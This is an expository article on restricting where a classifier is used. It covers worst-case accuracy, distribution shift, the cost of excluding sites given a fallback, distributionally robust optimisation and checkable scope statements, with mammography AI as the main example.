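# Restricting Where a Classifier Is Used: Worst-Case Accuracy, and Monitoring and Updating the Restriction

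## What a classifier's scope is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually summarise how well a classifier works by its average performance over many test cases. A classifier with a good average can still fail badly at one hospital, on one type of device or in one language. One remedy is to restrict the classifier's scope by no longer using it where it fails and handling those cases another way.

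The breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen takes its mammograms on machines from three manufacturers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 of the programme's mammograms from 2022 and 2023, giving each a score from 0 to 100. They simulated a rule that sends a woman for further tests if her mammogram scores 23 or more. They chose 23 because it gave the best combination of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of cancer-free mammograms not flagged) across all the machines together. Sensitivity was 83.8% overall, but it was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machine, where the rule missed 12 of 35 cancers.

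The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47.8% to 80.9%. The difference in scores, however, appears across thousands of images. The median was 10 on Siemens, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and a large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women. The product's licence covered all three machines, but according to an iCAD executive most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic equipment. Blum and colleagues suspect that the product was trained on too few Philips images, though they cannot rule out differences in image processing or quality.

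The programme could respond to the classifier's failure on the Philips machine in three ways. It could improve the classifier there, but a separate cut-off of 16 for Philips images raises sensitivity only to 77.1%, which leaves 8 of the 35 cancers unflagged, and retraining would probably fall to the vendor. It could accept the failure because the overall figures look tolerable. Or it could stop using the classifier on Philips images and let two radiologists read them, as they do now. Blum and colleagues raise this last option. When they left out the Philips images, the simulated rule found 4.91 cancers per thousand women and the radiologists found 4.85; with Philips included, the figures were 4.81 and 5.07. The comparison without Philips is generous to the classifier, because it flagged nearly a quarter of those mammograms, while radiologists recalled about 3% of the women.

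### The basic terms

A *data distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each correct label goes with it, written as a joint probability P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. Mammograms from the Philips machine, paired with whether each woman had cancer, follow a different distribution from those taken on the Siemens machine. A *site* is one identifiable source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, region, device type or language. The Swiss programme has six screening locations, but treating its three machine types as the sites is more informative for this classifier.

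*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it now receives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of P(x, y) changes:

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change, so P(x) differs, while the relation P(y|x) between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
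- In *label shift* the frequencies of the labels change, so P(y) differs, while P(x|y), the look of each category, stays the same. A disease may be commoner in one clinic than in another but look alike in both.
- In *concept shift* the relation P(y|x) itself changes while the inputs stay the same. Patients with the same recorded characteristics may survive more often after surgery improves.

Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Label frequencies therefore differed, but patients' ages and tumour sizes also varied between centres. The paper also describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland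 between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes had evidently changed, and so had the mix of patients, who were older on average by the end.

A *harmful shift* lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance, and not every shift does so. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford its sensitivity for edema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which is one case in 121. The network still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well, but the old cut-off was in the wrong place. In Hanoi its average ranking performance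 went up, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner. So a change of hospital is a reason to check for harm, but it doesn't show whether there is any.

A classifier's *scope* is the set of data distributions on which people intend to use it and expect it to perform. The Swiss product's licensed scope included all three machines. A programme that stopped using it on the Philips machine would narrow that scope to the other two.

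*Worst-case accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all the distributions in the scope. If S is the scope and A(P) is the accuracy on distribution P, then

$$A_{\min}(S) = \min_{P \in S} A(P).$$

"Accuracy" here means whichever performance measure matters to the user, and the choice of measure can reverse which machine looks worst. Philips has the lowest sensitivity of the machines in the Swiss study, and dropping it raises the worst-case sensitivity from 65.7% to 90.5%. Yet Philips also has the highest share of mammograms classified correctly, about 95% compared with less than 78% on the other two machines, because the rule flagged few Philips images and almost all mammograms are free of cancer. A hospital that monitored only the share classified correctly would withdraw the classifier from the wrong machines.

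The *fallback* is whatever handles cases outside the scope: a human reader, an older rule, or no service at all. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied a Google system that would replace the second of two human readers in British screening. They concluded that services would still need a human second reader available, because some images fail technically or lie outside the system's intended use.

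*Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier handles. In the Swiss programme, it would be about 75% if the scope excluded the Philips machine. *Average utility* is the expected value per case over everyone served, whether the classifier or the fallback handles their case. For a screening programme, that might mean the benefit of cancers found minus the harm of needless recalls, averaged over the women on all three machines. Because average utility includes the fallback cases, it can fall when worst-case accuracy rises, for instance if the people left outside the scope get nothing.

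### Restriction, abstention and robust training

An abstaining classifier declines individual inputs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should withhold a doubtful answer. In the usual formulation, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) sets out, a selection function s accompanies the predictor f. The system outputs f(x) when s(x) = 1 and nothing when s(x) = 0. The designer trades the error rate on accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, which this literature also calls coverage. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which declines inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, from novelty rejection, which declines inputs unlike the training data.

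Restricting the scope is a decision about whole distributions rather than single images. Three quarters of the Philips mammograms, for example, scored 6 or lower, far below the cut-off of 23. A system that referred scores near the cut-off to a radiologist would therefore pass most of these images as clear. The evidence against using the classifier on that machine is its record over all the cancers there, which cannot be seen in any single image.

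Abstention can still help inside a site, though it can leave many errors. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of their network's positive findings in Hanoi, the share that were false dropped from 56.6% to 42.1%.

Novelty rejection is closer to restricting scope, since images from an unfamiliar machine may well look unfamiliar. A restricted classifier also needs a run-time check, a *gate*, that sends each case to the classifier or to the fallback. But the gate only applies a decision that someone has already made about which distributions are in scope. In the Swiss programme the gate could be trivial, since staff know which machine took each picture.

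Robust training changes the model and keeps every group in scope. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training data, so a small group with a high error rate has little influence on the result. Group-robust learning, as *ProME* (2026) defines it, instead controls the error of the worst-off group. In an income-prediction test in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 0.55 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.08. Group DRO, a standard group-robust method, raised the average to 0.70 and the worst group to 0.56, and the paper's own method raised the worst group to 0.61. That may still be too low for the intended use, in which case someone must decide whether to use the classifier for that group at all.

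These measures can be combined. The Swiss programme could ask for a version of the product trained on more Philips images, keep the product off the Philips machine until the new version has been shown to work, and meanwhile pass borderline Siemens images to a radiologist. But the measures address different problems, and success with one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a classifier that abstains sensibly on the distributions its developers tested may abstain badly on a new one.

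### Why a performance claim needs a population

The Swiss product's reported sensitivity of 83.8% is correct for a programme in which 35 of 130 cancers were imaged on a Philips machine. With the same software and cut-off, a hospital with only Philips machines should expect something nearer 66%, and a hospital with none should expect about 90%. Sensitivity depends on the mix of patients and machines as well as the software, so a hospital can do almost nothing with the figure unless it knows the mix.

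*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of measurement validity, meaning whether a measurement supports the claim people base on it. Its main case is automated driving. California has had companies report how far they test their vehicles and how often the automated system disengages. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each company chooses its own routes, vehicles and conditions, so a low rate may reflect easy roads. More data of the same kind would not fix this. The paper also discusses a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with a benchmark for human drivers. That study includes the mileage figures that raw crash counts lack, but its conclusions apply only to the places and driving conditions it matched.

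Lin and colleagues argue that the deployment distribution *defines* the population to which a claim applies, so specifying the domain is "part of the claim itself". Machine-learning researchers commonly treat distribution shift instead as an obstacle to generalisation that a good enough model would overcome. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state the deployment distribution, and the scope over which the claim is to hold, before they interpret any operational data. Their position paper reports no new measurements and mostly concerns comparisons between systems, but the point about domains also applies to a single system, such as one product used with three mammography machines.

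Medical statisticians had already made much the same argument. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) consider a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use it, the relevant evidence is how it performs on Hospital A's patients. If Hospital B in London then wants to use it, Hospital B needs new evidence, even though the model hasn't changed. They argue that calling a model "validated" is meaningless unless one says which population and setting it was validated for. A narrower claim also takes less evidence to support. A model intended only for Hospital A, and built on plenty of Hospital A's data, may need no test anywhere else.

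The population matters more for some models than for others. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled c-statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, was 0.77. The plausible range for a new cohort ran from 0.63, not far above guessing, to 0.87. Other models rank patients more consistently across populations, but the score needed to catch a given share of cases changes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the score at which Epic's updated sepsis model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one institution to 37 at another. A claim that the model catches 60% of cases at a score of 20 would therefore be false at most hospitals.

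The description of a scope should also include the time period. Kelly and colleagues set the Google system's cut-off with data from about 2016, then ran it silently at two London screening services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%, and the team had to change the cut-off after about two weeks. Van Calster and colleagues conclude from examples like these that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because success in dozens of places cannot guarantee success in the next place or the next year. The more workable reading of this is that a scope is a claim based on evidence, and that the evidence can go out of date. A strict reading would make it impossible to vouch for any scope.

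Anyone who has to state which population a claim covers can also choose a smaller one. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) made this point early, in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*. They write that where developers struggle to build a model that is reliable across the whole intended domain, "it may be necessary to restrict the target domain", for example to one patient group, a small set of sensors, or a particular camera angle and lighting. The suggestion takes up a few lines of a long survey, with no method for choosing what to leave out and no estimate of what would be lost. They warn in a footnote that a product for only some patients may discriminate unfairly against the rest.

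Medical device law includes a similar concept. Petersen and colleagues explain that manufacturers must specify a device's intended use, including the patient population, the user and the environment, and that one accepted way to reduce a risk is to modify that use. Safety engineers in other fields have also long certified systems only for stated conditions. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) explains that they first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is to work, and then analyse hazards and decide what risk is acceptable. Machine learning has tended to begin by gathering data from as many sources as possible, often data collected for another purpose. Its statistical guarantees cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system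 is used mostly on kinds of input that were rare in those data.

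## Why a smaller scope raises the worst case, and what it costs

Removing a site from a classifier's scope can raise worst-case accuracy in two ways. The same model may have a higher minimum accuracy over the remaining sites, and developers may be able to build a better model once it no longer has to work at the excluded site. A person or another method still has to handle the excluded cases, so the downside depends on how many there are and how good that fallback is.

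### The same model on fewer sites

Take a fixed model with accuracy A(P) on each distribution P, and let S′ be a smaller scope contained in S. Every distribution in S′ also belongs to S, so the minimum over S already takes it into account. Therefore

$$S' \subseteq S \;\Rightarrow\; A_{\min}(S') \ge A_{\min}(S).$$

With a finite list of sites, the minimum rises only if S′ leaves out every site where the model does worst. If two hospitals tie for last place at 68%, dropping one of them gains nothing, and neither does dropping a hospital from the middle of the list. (Measured accuracies also contain sampling error, so the hospital that looks worst may not be.)

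Excluding the hospital raises worst-case accuracy without changing the model, so patients at the remaining hospitals get no better diagnoses. People can truthfully make a stronger claim about the classifier, but patients at the excluded hospital benefit only if the fallback serves them better.

A scope of several sites also covers mixtures of them, such as a reading centre that pools images from five hospitals in unknown proportions. Mixtures add no new worst case. Accuracy is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it is linear in the distribution. If site i contributes a share λᵢ of the cases, then

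$$A\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i P_i\Big) = \sum_i \lambda_i A(P_i) \ge \min_i A(P_i).$$

*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) proves the same result for a harder case, in which each site's distribution is itself uncertain. The worst expected loss over all mixtures is then the largest of the sites' own worst-case losses, so a tester who has checked each site separately doesn't need to test mixtures of them.

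The argument assumes that each site's own distribution doesn't change, but a site is usually a mixture too. If one of the Swiss screening locations replaced its Siemens machine with a Philips, its sensitivity could fall below anything the programme had measured at any location. The argument also fails for performance measures that compare cases with each other. For example, a model might give every sick patient a score of 0.4 and every healthy patient 0.3 at one hospital, but give sick patients 0.9 and healthy patients 0.8 at another. It ranks patients perfectly within each hospital, so its c-statistic is 1 at both. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients to a pooled sample and have the same disease rate, a quarter of the sick–healthy pairs will match a sick patient from the first with a healthy patient from the second. The model ranks those pairs the wrong way round, so the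 pooled c-statistic is 0.75.

### A better model for fewer sites

Now let developers choose the model as well. The best worst-case accuracy that any model f can achieve over S is

$$M(S) = \max_f \min_{P \in S} A_f(P).$$

Narrowing the scope cannot lower the minimum for any model, so it cannot lower the best of those minima, and M(S′) ≥ M(S). How much M rises depends on what the model had to give up to work at the excluded site.

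In a small example, a classifier predicts one of two equally common labels from two yes-or-no features. The first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time at every site. The second agrees 90% of the time at site A, 80% at site A′ and 10% at site B. Given the label, the two features are independent.

Suppose the scope is A and B, and we pool equal numbers of cases from the two sites. The second feature agrees with the label in half of the pooled cases, so it doesn't help predict the label on its own. It doesn't help in combination with the first feature either, because the two are independent given the label. No rule can therefore do better on the pool than following the first feature, which is right 75% of the time. A rule's accuracy on the pool is the average of its accuracies at A and B, so no rule can exceed 75% at both.

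If the scope is A and A′ instead, a rule based on the second feature is right 90% of the time at A and 80% at A′. No rule can beat 80% at A′, even by using both features, because when the two features disagree there, the second is right more often (only the second is right in 20% of all cases, and only the first in 15%). The guarantee is therefore 80%, five percentage points higher than for A and B.

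The two effects can occur separately. If a team already uses the second feature at all three sites, dropping B raises its worst-case accuracy from 10% to 80% without any change to the model. A team that uses the first feature has 75% accuracy at every site, so its worst case stays at 75% after dropping B until it replaces its model.

The 75% limit also assumes that the rule has no information about which site a case comes from. At B the second feature is wrong 90% of the time, so reversing it gives the right answer 90% of the time. A model that has the site as an input can therefore be right 90% of the time at both A and B. If developers have enough labelled data from a troublesome site, they may do better to build a separate model for it than to exclude it.

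Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built this example out of images. The task was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. They coloured each image red or green, with colour as the second feature, and corrupted a quarter of the labels so that the digit's shape was right only 75% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way on A and A′ scored 87.4% there (slightly above the theoretical 85%, presumably because it had memorised some training images) and 17.1% at B. A network trained with their own method, which favours features whose relation to the label is the same at every training site, scored 70.8% at A and A′ and 66.9% at B.

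So a network that also worked at B was much less accurate at the other two sites. That loss is worth accepting if the network must be used at B, but not if there is a decent fallback there. Methods of this kind can also do worse than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the image task to the two-feature problem and then changed the numbers, so that the first feature was right 90% of the time and the second was right 80% or 75% of the time at the training sites. A simplified form of the method, which practical implementations approximate, then had a squared-error loss of 0.38 at the flipped site, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training.

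The narrower model, which relies on colour, is excellent at A, but it is wrong nine times out of ten when a case from B reaches it by mistake. The higher guarantee therefore depends on how reliably the gate keeps such cases out.

Features do reverse in practice, though seldom so completely. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again. It trained its model on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October it launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion; it had never before offered more than 20% off. Receiving large discounts by email went with a higher chance of leaving among the earlier customers but a lower chance among the later ones. The c-statistic of a neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.676, so most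 of the model's 368 features evidently still worked.

### What an exclusion costs

Let site i have a share wᵢ of all cases. Let uᵢ be the expected value per case of using the classifier there, and vᵢ the expected value of using the fallback, net of what the fallback costs. Excluding the site changes nothing for anyone else, so it lowers average utility by

$$w_i\,(u_i - v_i).$$

If the fallback is better than the classifier at that site, the cost is negative and average utility rises.

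Consider five hospitals, A to E, separate from the sites in the last example. A correct decision by the classifier is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, so its utility equals its accuracy. The fallback is worth 0.75 per case at every hospital.

| Hospital | Share of cases | Classifier's accuracy | Cost of excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.94 | 0.0760 |
| B | 30% | 0.92 | 0.0510 |
| C | 20% | 0.90 | 0.0300 |
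| D | 7% | 0.81 | 0.0042 |
| E | 3% | 0.68 | −0.0021 |

Excluding E is worth doing even for someone who cares only about the average. Excluding D as well loses the equivalent of 42 correct decisions in every 10,000 cases but raises the lowest accuracy in scope by nine points. Excluding C too loses the equivalent of another 300 and raises the minimum by only two points. For each point of worst-case accuracy gained, excluding C loses about thirty times as much as excluding D.

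Excluding the sites where a classifier is least accurate tends to sacrifice the least benefit, because the classifier has little or no advantage over the fallback there. The loss is smaller still when those sites are small, as they often are if developers trained the model mostly on data from large sites.

That reasoning assumes the fallback is equally good everywhere, and it may not be. E may have old equipment, for example, and its images may be hard for people to read too. If the fallback's utility at E is only 0.60, excluding E lowers average utility by 0.0024 instead of raising it.

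The minimum in scope also leaves out the people whom the fallback serves. The lowest accuracy that anyone in the whole population gets is

$$\min\Big(\min_{i \in S} a_i,\; \min_{i \notin S} b_i\Big),$$

where aᵢ is the classifier's accuracy at site i and bᵢ is the fallback's. A net value of 0.75 could come from an older rule that costs nothing and is right 75% of the time. It could also come from a human reader who is right 85% of the time and whose work costs the equivalent of 0.10 per case. The two have the same effect on average utility and different effects on the worst case.

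| Hospitals in scope | Coverage | Average utility | Lowest accuracy in scope | Lowest for anyone, older rule as fallback | Lowest for anyone, human reader as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 100% | 0.909 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A, B, C, D | 97% | 0.911 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| A, B, C | 90% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| A, B | 70% | 0.877 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

If the older rule is the fallback, a vendor could exclude D and E and advertise a rise in the worst case from 0.68 to 0.90. Across the whole population, however, the worst case rises no higher than 0.75. D's patients are worse off, because the classifier is right 81% of the time for them and the rule only 75%. If human readers are the fallback, excluding D helps its patients but takes up the readers' time. Anyone who reports the in-scope minimum should report the fallback's accuracy beside it.

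### When the bargain fails

The loss from excluding cases is their share of the total multiplied by the difference in value between the classifier and the fallback on those cases. A large excluded share is therefore a problem when the classifier is appreciably better than the fallback, as at Hospital C. It isn't always a problem. The Philips machine took about a quarter of the Swiss mammograms, but the radiologists found more of the cancers in those than the classifier did. A large share can also make the fallback worse, because a team that comfortably reads 3% of the cases may be slow or careless when it has to read 30%.

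If the fallback is worse than the classifier, every exclusion lowers average utility. In the extreme case, patients outside the scope get no service. If no service is worth 0, excluding E lowers average utility from 0.909 to 0.889, and excluding both D and E lowers it to 0.832. A classifier that is right 68% of the time may be well worth having where there is no doctor to ask. But a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, in which case the classifier's value at E could be below zero. Conclusions from examples like this one therefore depend heavily on the assumption that a mistake is worth 0.

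The loss from excluding a hospital also depends on the stakes of its decisions. If each decision at hospital D matters ten times as much as a decision elsewhere, perhaps because D treats the sickest patients, excluding D causes a loss of 0.042 on the original scale. This is more than the loss from excluding C, which has nearly three times as many cases. Higher stakes make it more important to use whichever is better at a hospital, the classifier or the fallback, so they don't always favour caution. An average also doesn't measure whether it is fair to exclude the people affected.

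### The same trade in distributionally robust optimisation

Researchers in operations research and statistics have studied a close relative of this problem. In *distributionally robust optimisation*, a planner names a set of distributions that might turn out to be the true one, called an *uncertainty set* or ambiguity set, and looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply this to training a model with parameters θ:

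$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q \,\|\, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X)].$$

Here P₀ is the distribution that produced the training data, D measures how far another distribution Q is from it, and ℓ is the loss on a case X. The radius ρ sets the size of the uncertainty set. When ρ = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary training. As ρ grows, the set includes more distributions, so the worst-case loss of any fixed model never decreases, for the same reason that expanding the scope never raises the minimum accuracy.

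What the planner pays for a larger set is average performance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for a small set of size ε the worst-case cost of a decision is approximately

$$\text{expected cost} + g(\varepsilon) \times \text{sensitivity},$$

where g is an increasing function and the sensitivity is a measure of how widely the decision's costs are spread. Choosing the size of the set therefore amounts to choosing how much expected performance to give up for less sensitivity to a wrong model.

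Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. Demand averages 10 units most of the time, but one time in ten it comes from a distribution that averages 100. If the shop ignores uncertainty about the model, it should order 24 units, for an expected profit of 13.2. A fairly small uncertainty set reduces the sensitivity from 211 to 190 and the expected profit to 10.3, a loss of 22%. A much larger set leads to an order of 44 units and an expected profit of only 3.3. Because robustness is expensive in this problem, they suggest changing the problem. If the shop can pay for an option to return unsold goods, it gets more robustness for the same loss of profit. The counterpart for a classifier would be to improve the fallback, which reduces the loss from every exclusion.

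An uncertainty set resembles a scope, but it usually consists of hypothetical distributions instead of identified sites, which can make it far more pessimistic. In one version that Duchi and Namkoong discuss, the set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the cases. The classifier in the five-hospital example is wrong in 9.1% of cases. If the given share is 10%, the set includes a group that consists almost entirely of those errors, with an accuracy of about 9%. The patients at D and E also make up 10% of the total, but the classifier is right for 77% of them, so someone who knows which groups are real can guarantee a much higher worst-case accuracy.

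Robust training also provides no fallback. When a planner shrinks the uncertainty set, the model keeps answering cases from outside it, but they are no longer protected. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) reports that a network trained on the coloured digits from sites A and A′ with group DRO, a group-robust method, scored 29.0% at site B, compared with 27.9% for ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues had explained why: under mild conditions, minimising the worst error across the training sites is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their errors. Colour is the better feature in every mixture of A and A′, so no choice of weights makes the network stop using it.

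### How to choose the set

The guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set contains the distribution that the model meets in use. For cases where it doesn't, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the model's excess loss in its new setting by a sum of terms. Only two depend on the set's radius. The first is proportional to the distance between the new distribution and the nearest member of the set, and it shrinks as the radius grows. The second is a penalty for robustness, which grows with the radius. Enlarging the set therefore helps it cover the real shift, but making it too large sacrifices performance to guard against shifts that don't occur.

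Choosing the best radius requires some advance knowledge of the shift. Distributionally robust optimisation does well when Li and colleagues assume that the shift's size is known but its direction is not, because the planner can set the radius to that size. They find that another method, robust satisficing, can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. With this method, the planner sets a tolerable loss instead of a radius, and the method limits how fast the loss can grow beyond that level as the distribution shifts further.

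Nobody can choose sensibly without some information about the new distribution. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, point out that if it may differ arbitrarily from the old one, the training data contain nothing useful about it. They recommend assuming some structure, such as covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, one only needs to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, which is possible from new data without labels. This gives less conservative decisions if the assumption is true. Eastwood and colleagues object that in real settings such assumptions are "both difficult to justify and impossible to test". That is too strong when labelled data from the new site exist, because one can compare the relation between inputs and labels directly. Before the labels arrive, their objection is reasonable. The online retailer had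 no churn outcomes for its post-promotion customers until up to a year after they first bought, and assuming covariate shift would have been wrong.

Planners have often set the size of an uncertainty set by convention, making it large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Gotoh and colleagues reject this because a confidence level has no particular connection with good performance. They propose that planners plot expected cost against sensitivity for a range of sizes and pick a point. They also insist on choosing the kind of set carefully. In the shop example, a differently shaped set led the shop to order 18 units, fewer than the 24 it would have ordered if it had ignored uncertainty, and made it more vulnerable to a surge in demand.

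Other recent work makes the set more detailed instead of just smaller. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) divides it into several subsets whose probabilities are uncertain. Dividing it more finely generally makes the solution less conservative, and with only one subset the method reduces to plain worst-case planning. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) compares three sets that each contain 85% of the observed outcomes. It fits the shape of one set to the decision at hand, and that set has a lower worst-case loss because it avoids the directions in which losses are high.

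None of this gives a formula for the right set. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice an important open question and offer rules of thumb, such as tuning the radius on a small sample from a group known to do worse than average. For someone restricting a classifier's scope, the most useful idea is probably the plot that Gotoh and colleagues recommend. The table of hospitals gives four points on such a plot and shows that the third exclusion brings very little improvement. A hospital network also has an advantage over the shop because it can often list its sites and test the classifier at each one.

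### A guarantee for most sites

A worst-case guarantee is only as good as the worst site, and a single hopeless site can ruin it. *Quantile risk minimisation*, which Eastwood and colleagues propose, relaxes the requirement. Treat the site e as a random draw from a population of sites, and let R^e(f) be the model's expected loss there. Instead of the largest loss, the developer minimises the loss that a proportion α of sites do not exceed:

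$$\min_f \; \inf\{\, t : \Pr_e\big(R^e(f) \le t\big) \ge \alpha \,\}.$$

Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, and α = 0.5 gives the median site. With α = 0.9, the developer accepts that the model may do worse than the stated level at one site in ten.

In practice, developers know the losses at only a limited number of training sites. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to these losses, with a tail that extends beyond the largest one observed, and minimise the chosen quantile of the curve. They tested this on animal photographs from automatic cameras, using 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. Ordinary training gave an average loss of 1.31 across the test cameras, a 90th-percentile loss of 2.73 and a maximum loss of 5.25. Their method with α = 0.9 gave 0.98, 1.81 and 4.48. Group DRO, which aims at the worst case, had a larger maximum loss than either, 5.54, so doing well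 at the worst training camera evidently did not carry over to the worst new one.

The lower average is surprising, since one would expect a better tail to come with a worse average. Eastwood and colleagues suspect that the test cameras were too few or unrepresentative. On a second task, predicting properties of molecules, the average loss rose slightly with α = 0.99, from 0.051 to 0.053, while the largest loss fell from 16.04 to 7.16.

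Reading α as a probability of success requires that the training sites and future sites are independent draws from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, because hospitals share funders and suppliers. To satisfy the assumption, they suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training with the desired α, and deploying the system at all American hospitals, where it should succeed with probability of about α. This is expensive, and it could still fail at hospitals that open later. With only a handful of training sites, a larger α still makes the model more conservative, but α should not be read as a probability of success.

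The quantile also counts sites, not patients, and does not identify which sites fail. If the five hospitals are the whole population and α = 0.8, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.81, the same as when the network excludes E. But E's patients still get a classifier that is right 68% of the time, and they are not told. To exclude E, the network must first test there to learn that E is the problem. A quantile guarantee is more useful for hospitals that have not yet joined, because nobody has data from them.

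## Writing down a scope that can be checked

A hospital network that excludes Hospital E from the scope has to recognise E's cases when they arrive. This is easy if the scope is a list of hospitals, but many scopes also depend on the machine, the patients or the image quality. Nobody can tell from one mammogram which data distribution it came from, so people have to describe the scope by what they can observe, and the description only approximates the set of distributions they intend.

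Developers can put such a description in a *model card*, a one- or two-page summary that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed publishing with each model. One field lists out-of-scope uses, and an example from the paper is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Software can check this by counting tokens. But a model card doesn't stop anyone from using the model on shorter texts, and developers don't have to state in this field what should happen to those texts instead.

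### From a vague statement to a checkable one

The developer first lists the attributes that vary in use and could plausibly affect performance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at groups of people, instruments and environments. For a classifier of medical images, the list would include at least the site, device, patients, date and image quality. For a classifier that sorts patients' messages, it would also include the language. The developer then gives each attribute an allowed range, based on where the classifier has been tested, and states how staff or software will observe the attribute when a case arrives. Finally, the developer names the fallback.

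Suppose the Swiss screening programme decided to use its classifier only on images from Siemens and GE machines. A vague scope statement might read: "The software is intended for good-quality mammograms from women attending routine screening." A vendor and an inspector could disagree about whether an image qualifies, and this statement would not settle the disagreement. The following version would settle it. Its details are invented, apart from the locations, the machines and the cut-off.

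| Attribute | Allowed values | Source at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The programme's six screening locations | Location code in the booking system |
| Device | Siemens or GE, with an approved version of the image-processing software | Manufacturer and version fields in the image file |
| Population | Women aged 50 to 74 with no symptoms and no breast implants | Date of birth and questionnaire in the appointment record |
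| Time | Up to 12 months after the last test of the cut-off | Date in the image file |
| Image quality | All four standard views present and accepted by the radiographer | View labels in the file and the radiographer's entry |

*If any value is missing or outside its range, two radiologists read the mammogram without the classifier. Within these limits, the programme expects the classifier to flag at least 85% of cancers at a cut-off of 23.*

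An inspector could take last month's cases and count the violations without knowing how the classifier works. Without the rule for missing values, a blank field might let a case through. The inspector can also test the classifier against the performance target.

### Operational design domains

Automated driving has the most developed tradition of writing such statements. There, the *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system or one of its features. The definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. For example, the domain of a motorway-driving feature might be dry, divided motorways in daylight.

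The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the idea to machine learning in aircraft. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain refines it for the component that contains the model and its data processing, because the system-level description is too coarse to guide the choice of training data. Developers are meant to use the finer description to select data and to monitor incoming data during operation.

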